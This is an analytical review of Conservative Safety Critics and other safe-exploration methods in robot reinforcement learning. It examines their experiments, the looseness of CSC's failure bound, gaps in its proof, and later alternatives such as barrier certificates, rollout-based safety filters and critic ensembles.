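| Steer a car through a similar maze | 25 time steps spent inside traps |
| Push an upright block with a robot arm | The block topples |
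| Push a block within a marked area | The block's centre leaves the area |
| Walk with a Laikago quadruped | The robot falls |

Walking was so difficult that every method started from a controller that could already keep the quadruped standing.

The experiments compared CSC with four other methods. One was trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a standard algorithm that also limits the size of each policy change but has no safety constraint. Another was a version of TRPO that subtracted 10 from the reward for every failure. A third, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), enforces a limit on a cost, but its designers assumed a cost signal at every time step, so a single yes-or-no failure signal puts it at a disadvantage.

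The fourth competitor used an ensemble of 20 critics adapted from *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017), another paper Levine co-authored. In the original method, a robot learns one policy for its task and another for returning to its starting position. Before each action, critics estimate how well the robot could return afterwards. If any estimate is too low, the robot abandons the attempt and starts to return. In a simulated pushing task, this method reached the same final reward as ordinary training but needed half as many manual resets. With one critic instead of an ensemble, the robot failed to learn the task and still needed many resets.

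CSC reduced failure rates by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods, with similar or better task rewards. CPO and the ensemble also came close to zero failures eventually, but CSC got there much earlier, which matters for safety during training. An appendix shows the same comparison for all five tasks but gives χ as 0.05 instead of 0.03.

Lowering χ reduced failures in every task but slowed the rise in reward. If the robot followed the 100-draw rule as the paper words it, the threshold did not change which action it took, so this effect must have come from λ. Quite a few failures occurred even at χ = 0, and Bharadhwaj and colleagues attributed them mainly to the critic's large errors early in training. Failure rates fell below the specified limits after about 500 episodes, or up to 250,000 time steps, which would be a long time for a physical robot.

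Before training in the car task, Bharadhwaj and colleagues added 1,000 recorded time steps to the buffer, the equivalent of two full episodes, and labeled each step safe or unsafe. With this small amount of prior data, all the methods failed less often, and CSC improved markedly. The researchers credited CSC's conservative critic, since conservative Q-learning was designed for prerecorded data. The labels also contained information that the robot normally lacks. A state was labeled unsafe whenever the car was inside a trap, whereas the usual signal arrives only after 25 time steps there.

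### Whether overestimation explains the results

Bharadhwaj and colleagues varied α, which sets the amount of overestimation, over a 100-fold range (0.05, 0.5 and 5) and found nearly the same performance. The results should have changed if overestimating danger is what makes CSC safer. They used 0.5 in the experiments.

The 100-draw rule may be part of the explanation, because it depends only on which estimate is lowest. In the walking example, long steps get a higher estimate than short steps at all three values of α, so the robot takes short steps in each case. The amount of data may matter too. Kumar and colleagues showed that the α needed for their bound shrinks as the dataset grows, so even 0.05 may have been more than enough.

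Most of the improvement may also have come from other parts of the method. Choosing the apparently safest of 100 actions is a strong safety measure even with an ordinary critic, and λ also discourages risky behaviour. Setting α = 0 in one run and removing the screening in another would show how much the overestimation and the choice among 100 actions each add, but Bharadhwaj and colleagues reported neither run. Their comparison with the ensemble is the nearest substitute, but it replaces one source of caution with another instead of removing one.

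Eysenbach and colleagues had found something similar when they compared three rules for abandoning an attempt: when all the critics gave a low estimate, when the average was low, and when any single estimate was low. In a small grid world, only the first and least cautious rule allowed efficient exploration. In the continuous robot tasks, the choice made little difference, and they concluded that much of the ensemble's benefit came from less biased predictions in new situations. The degree of pessimism did matter in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), where more pessimism during learning made an agent satisfy its constraint more reliably but explore less.

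A more direct test of the critic raises doubts about CSC's loss. In *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision*, Chen, Francis and colleagues (2021) trained CSC's critic and SQRL's plain critic on the same randomly generated data from two simple control problems whose safe states can be calculated exactly. They then measured how well each critic separated safe from unsafe states. CSC's critic overestimated danger as intended, but it consistently separated the states less well than SQRL's. It did best at α = 0.01, the smallest value they tried, and at α = 0 its loss is the same as SQRL's.

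The test doesn't settle the question for CSC as a whole. Its data came from a random policy, while the critics had to evaluate the best possible safety controller. The two choose very different actions, so π/β is often far from 1 and the penalty heavily distorts the estimates. During CSC's own training, the KL limit keeps successive policies closer together. Chen and colleagues also compared different states, whereas CSC has to rank actions within a single state when it screens them. Still, the result suggests that a critic can become more cautious and less informative at the same time.

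Some overestimation is desirable because, if 100 actions are equally risky and the critic's estimates contain random errors, the lowest estimate will almost always be too low. With a true risk of 0.10 and independent, bell-shaped errors with a standard deviation of 0.02, the lowest of 100 estimates averages about 0.05. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports a related bias in practice. During training, the critics of CPO and another constrained method consistently underestimated the true costs, averaged over 1,000 episodes.

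Gao and colleagues' remedy stores unsafe states and adds a cost to states that resemble them. When they replaced this with a constant cost everywhere, performance fell, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. Kahn and colleagues had also found that uniform caution worked less well than caution in unfamiliar places. CSC's penalty also varies, but it depends on how the policy's choices differ from the recorded ones, which may not correspond to where the danger is.

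## Judging whether training will be safe: the failure bound, later tests and current alternatives

The CSC paper proves an upper bound on the probability of failure after every policy update. Such a guarantee would matter a great deal to someone planning to train a real robot, but at the settings used in the experiments, the bound is too loose to guarantee anything.

### The failure bound

According to Theorem 1 of Bharadhwaj and colleagues, the failure probability V of the updated policy satisfies, with probability at least 1 − ω,

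$$V\le \chi+\zeta-\frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| χ | Failure limit set by the designer | 0.03 in the main comparisons |
| ζ | Error in the measured failure rate | Depends on the number of episodes |
| Δ | Average overestimate of the risk advantage | Not reported |
| γ | Discount factor | 0.99 |
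| δ | Limit on the policy change per update | 0.01 |
| ε_C | Largest average risk advantage of the new policy in any state, ignoring its sign | Not reported |

The error ζ can be large compared with χ. If a policy's true failure rate is 3% and a round has 100 episodes, the measured rate is typically off by about 1.7 percentage points. Quadrupling the number of episodes halves this error.

The last term allows for the change of policy, which can take the robot into states that the old policy's data hardly cover. With γ = 0.99, the critic's predictions extend roughly 100 steps ahead, and the formula squares this number. The last term is therefore √0.02 × 0.99 × 10,000 × ε_C, or about 1,400·ε_C.

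If the new policy's actions in a single state are on average one percentage point riskier than the old policy's, ε_C is at least 0.01 and the last term is at least 14. A limit of 14 on a probability is uninformative, since no probability exceeds 1. Unless the overestimate Δ offsets this term, the bound is informative only if ε_C is below about 0.0007. Because ε_C ignores whether risk rises or falls, an update that makes the robot safer in one state loosens the bound just as much.

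The critic's overestimation, Δ, is supposed to offset the last term of the bound. The bound subtracts 100·Δ, which cancels that term once Δ reaches 14·ε_C. Nobody can calculate ε_C before an update, so Bharadhwaj and colleagues assume a worst case of 2, which means Δ must exceed about 28. But they cap the critic's estimates at 1, so no choice of α can produce such an overestimate. Differences between probabilities cannot exceed 1, so the worst case could be lowered to 1, but Δ would still have to exceed about 14, which the cap also rules out.

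The actual overestimate is probably much smaller. If the buffer held only the previous policy's data and the policy moved as far as the KL limit allows, the penalty in a tabular critic would add about 0.01 to the average advantage in one training step at α = 0.5, enough to offset an ε_C of only 0.0007.

Smaller policy updates would tighten the bound, but they would have to be very small. To bring the last term down to 0.01 when ε_C is 0.01, the designer would have to shrink each update by a factor of 1,400, so the centre of a motor command's distribution could move by only 0.0001 standard deviations per update instead of 0.14.

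The paper defines V as the undiscounted probability of failing during an episode, but the inequality behind the theorem's proof holds for discounted failures, which count for less the later they happen. A robot that always fell at step 400 of a 500-step episode would have a discounted failure probability of about 0.018, which is within a limit of 0.03.

### From screened actions to the next policy

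Even with better numbers, the proof has a gap. The robot screens the actions its old policy proposes and carries out those that pass. The proof takes the limit on these screened actions and applies it to the new policy's average action, which has not been screened.

Suppose the old policy proposes a dangerous action 10% of the time in some state, and the check always rejects it. The robot never carries out the action, but the updated policy may still propose it about 10% of the time. The measured failure rate also describes the old policy with screening, and the old policy alone might fail far more often. The robot screens the new policy's actions too, so it may well be safer than the new policy on its own, but the theorem doesn't establish how much safer.

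The limit does not always hold for the screened actions either. If none of the 100 proposals passes, the robot acts anyway. This always happens once the recent failure rate exceeds χ, because no valid probability can then pass. The proof's starting assumption is therefore false when the robot is already failing too often.

The policy update could close part of the gap, because it directly penalises the new policy's estimated risk. If each update solved its constrained problem exactly, the new policy would satisfy the estimated constraint, but CSC only approximates the solution with gradient steps. Early in training there may be no solution, because a nearly random policy that fails in half its episodes is unlikely to reach a 3% failure rate in one small update.

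The paper's other theorems depend on further assumptions. Under Theorem 3, the total number of failures grows at most in proportion to √(|S||A|T), where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and T is the number of time steps. Four times as much training would at most double the limit on failures. But the theorem requires χ to shrink over time in proportion to 1/√t, while the main experiments kept it fixed. It also requires a finite number of states and actions, whereas joint angles and motor commands vary continuously, which makes the limit infinite. The proof also drops the last two terms of Theorem 1, a step that is valid only if the overestimate is large enough to cancel the term for the change in policy.

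Theorem 2 addresses how much the safety constraint slows learning by adding a term to the usual bound on the gap between the learned policy and the best one. At the paper's settings, the multiplier in this term can reach about 5,600. The term fades with training if the sum of all the values of λ stays bounded. Bharadhwaj and colleagues justify this assumption by stating that λ strictly decreases, but λ has to rise whenever the robot fails too often, or it could not enforce the limit on failures.

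Bharadhwaj and colleagues concede some of this, writing that their theory cannot account precisely for the network's errors early in training and that the cap of 100 proposals breaks the guarantee during that period. They also warn against just raising α, because a critic that greatly overestimated danger would reject every action. They defend the method with experiments in which failure rates soon fell below the limit and met it for most of training. This is reasonable evidence that CSC reduces failures in those five simulations. The theorem adds no numerical assurance for a new robot, and an expensive machine is most likely to break early in training.

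### CSC in a later comparison

Several later papers cite CSC without running it, but Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*. They used the original paper's settings on two simulated navigation tasks. In one, a small robot had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. In the other, it had to press the right buttons while also avoiding moving objects. Over two million time steps, CSC kept to the safety constraint better than the newer method constrained variational policy optimisation, but did worse at the tasks.

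This qualifies the original finding that CSC's safety came with little or no loss of reward. However, the comparison doesn't quite match the setting CSC was designed for, in which a single failure ends the episode. Here, the robot could accumulate up to 10 units of cost per episode.

Mani and colleagues attribute such overcaution to early failures, which can affect everything an agent learns later. They showed this in a small grid world where an agent had to cross an island without stepping into water. After some early penalties, an ordinary learning agent rated nearly every square as bad and moved back and forth between two or three squares near the start. It avoided the water but rarely reached the goal. An agent that also received its distance to the nearest water could tell risky squares from safe ones and learned the best route.

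Real tasks rarely provide such a distance, so Mani and colleagues trained a network to predict how many steps remain before an unsafe state. The policy receives the prediction as an extra input. In a simulated task where a robot hand turns a pen, adding this input to CPO reduced drops from 6,667 to 4,797 and raised average reward from 4,154 to 7,176. It also made CSC learn faster on the navigation tasks. CPO's performance did not improve when the added input was instead a single estimate of failure probability, similar to CSC's critic.

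Thousands of dropped pens are harmless in simulation. The experiment also had to allow some drops, because CPO learned to keep the hand still when the limit was 0.01 failures per episode.

### Training without any failures

Some machines cannot be allowed to fail even once. Luo and Ma argued in *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021) that CSC and similar methods can never meet that standard, because they learn what is dangerous by comparing safe attempts with unsafe ones. Bharadhwaj and colleagues accept this for an agent that has only a failure signal, so the disagreement is about whether a designer should train an agent with only that signal.

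Luo and Ma's method requires more knowledge from the designer, who specifies which states are unsafe and supplies a policy that is safe but does nothing useful, such as one that only keeps a pole balanced. The robot then learns a model of its own dynamics and a barrier certificate, a function that marks out a region of safe states. If the robot follows its current policy from any state in the region, every next state that is plausible under the model must also lie in the region. While exploring, the robot tries a new action only if the model predicts that the action will keep it in the region. Otherwise, it follows the certified policy. The region can grow as the model improves.

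This method had no safety violations on four simulated pole-balancing tasks, each run four times. The competing methods, which included SQRL but not CSC, had at least 80 unsafe episodes even on a simple pendulum, and often hundreds. SQRL had also received 40,000 time steps of earlier data, including unsafe attempts that did not count towards its total.

Luo and Ma chose tasks with only two to four state variables, partly because an accurate model of a more complex robot needs much more data. Their safety argument assumes that the model's range of predictions always contains the true next state, but they approximate this range with an ensemble of networks. The zero violations are therefore an experimental result that depends on the same kind of uncertainty estimate that the 2017 collision planner used.

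Another approach is to let the failures happen in simulation. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) first trained a safety policy only to return the system to a stable state. A separate policy then learned to reach different goals, and the safety policy took over whenever its critics predicted that recovery would take too long or be too risky. The researchers tested this on a simulated cart balancing a pole and a simulated drone. Over a whole exploration phase, the worst run had 27 mistakes with the cart and 7 with the drone, and some runs had none. The comparison did not include CSC.

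All the cart's mistakes happened after the safety policy had taken over, so the switch had come too late. In a typical case, the critics' estimates differed widely just before the failure. Kahn and colleagues' planner would have acted more cautiously in response to such disagreement, and Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues suggest adding it to the switching rule. With a stricter threshold, which triggered the switch earlier, the cart made no mistakes in any run, but it reached few of its goals.

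The quality of the safety policy mattered just as much. One pretrained version led to no mistakes in three runs, while another led to more than 25 in its worst run. Anyone using this approach on a real robot would need to find out how good their safety policy is before the robot starts exploring.

### Checking a way out before acting

A learned critic can be wrong about whether a robot will still be able to recover. The software can simulate the recovery instead of relying on the critic's prediction. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches on a simulated car, using safety filters that inspect each proposed action and replace it if it looks unsafe.

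The value-based filter used a trained network to assess whether the situation was safe, much as CSC uses its critic. The rollout-based filter simulated the proposed action followed by a learned emergency manoeuvre, and allowed the action only if the simulated car stopped without a violation. Both filters used the same emergency policy.

The car had to drive to a goal between pillars in one task and circle quickly inside a walled area in the other. Across five runs of each task, the rollout-based filter had no violations. The value-based filter had some, though fewer than CPO or an ordinary learning algorithm. Cars trained with the rollout-based filter did as well as the others at reaching the goal and better at circling. CSC was not tested, but the result suggests that a network's risk estimate is a weaker safeguard than a simulated recovery.

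Oh and colleagues also proved that a perfect filter does not reduce the performance a robot can eventually reach. A perfect filter intervenes only when an action would take the robot out of the largest set of states from which it can stay safe forever. Calculating that set exactly becomes impractical beyond about six continuous state variables. Their car had more than 40 observations, so they approximated the filter with neural networks.

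Unlike CSC, the simulated check needs a simulator that predicts the robot's motion accurately and a state known to be safe. Standing still is a safe state for a car on an empty track, but a quadruped in mid-stride can't simply stop. If the simulator uses the wrong friction value, it could predict that a physical robot can stop easily when it can't.

### Conservative starting policies and ensembles of critics

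*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) describes a method that requires a cautious policy to begin with, but not an exact simulator or a known stopping state. The designer can obtain the cautious policy from an imperfect simulator or recorded data. During each run, the software adds the cost so far to an estimate of how much more the robot would incur if it took the proposed action and then followed the cautious policy. If the total reaches the budget, the cautious policy takes over. For example, if the budget is 5 and the robot has already incurred a cost of 3, the cautious policy takes over when the estimated further cost reaches 2, ignoring discounting.

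The estimate is deliberately pessimistic. An ensemble of networks predicts the robot's motion, and the software adds a penalty to the future cost wherever their predictions disagree. This method combines the main ideas of Levine's two papers.

The researchers trained a real remote-controlled race car this way to reach a target behind three tyres, sending it commands 60 times a second. In an experiment with five random seeds, the car met the safety constraint throughout learning and by the end earned about twice the reward of its starting policy. This is stronger evidence for practical use than there is for CSC, which was tested only in simulation, although the study did not compare the two methods.

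The accompanying guarantee holds only if the starting policy is safe, the dynamics are smooth with known limits, and the model's uncertainty range contains the truth. It limits only the average cost, so it does not rule out a single bad crash.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) describes a more direct successor to the safety critic. Several critics each estimate the probability that a walking robot will stay upright for a fixed number of future steps, and the software bases its decision on the most pessimistic estimates. It then changes the proposed action as little as possible to improve the predicted safety, whereas CSC would draw another action at random.

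Ju and colleagues also address a problem that grows as training succeeds. Once a robot rarely falls, safe examples far outnumber failures in its data, and the critic can lose its ability to identify danger. They keep unsafe examples in a separate buffer and include a fixed share of them in every training batch. On a simulated quadruped subjected to pushes, noisy motor commands and uneven ground, the method reduced catastrophic failures while keeping rewards competitive. The study compared it with versions of a standard learning algorithm, but not with CSC. The comparison mainly tested how well the robot copes with disturbances, so it gives little indication of how many falls would occur during training.

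In *Arrive and Survive*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) found that a popular method for learning to reach goals gives too much weight to short attempts that end in failure. Their correction uses only a yes-or-no failure signal, as CSC does, and improved survival across twelve simulated tasks. But it doesn't limit failures during training, so it suits a robot that can learn in simulation first.

### How many test runs a real robot needs

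Without a usable theorem, a designer has to measure the failure rate, and confirming a low rate takes many episodes. To be 95% confident that a policy fails in fewer than 3% of episodes, the designer needs to see 99 episodes in a row without a failure. For a limit of one in a thousand, the designer needs about 3,000.

These figures assume that the policy stays fixed and that the test runs are independent and resemble later use. Training changes the policy with every update, so earlier test results may not apply to the current policy. The designer can freeze the policy at intervals and test it, but the robot could fail during any of those tests. Such failures are tolerable with a small race car, but before the first run of a machine that could injure someone, the designer needs a reliable way to stop it.
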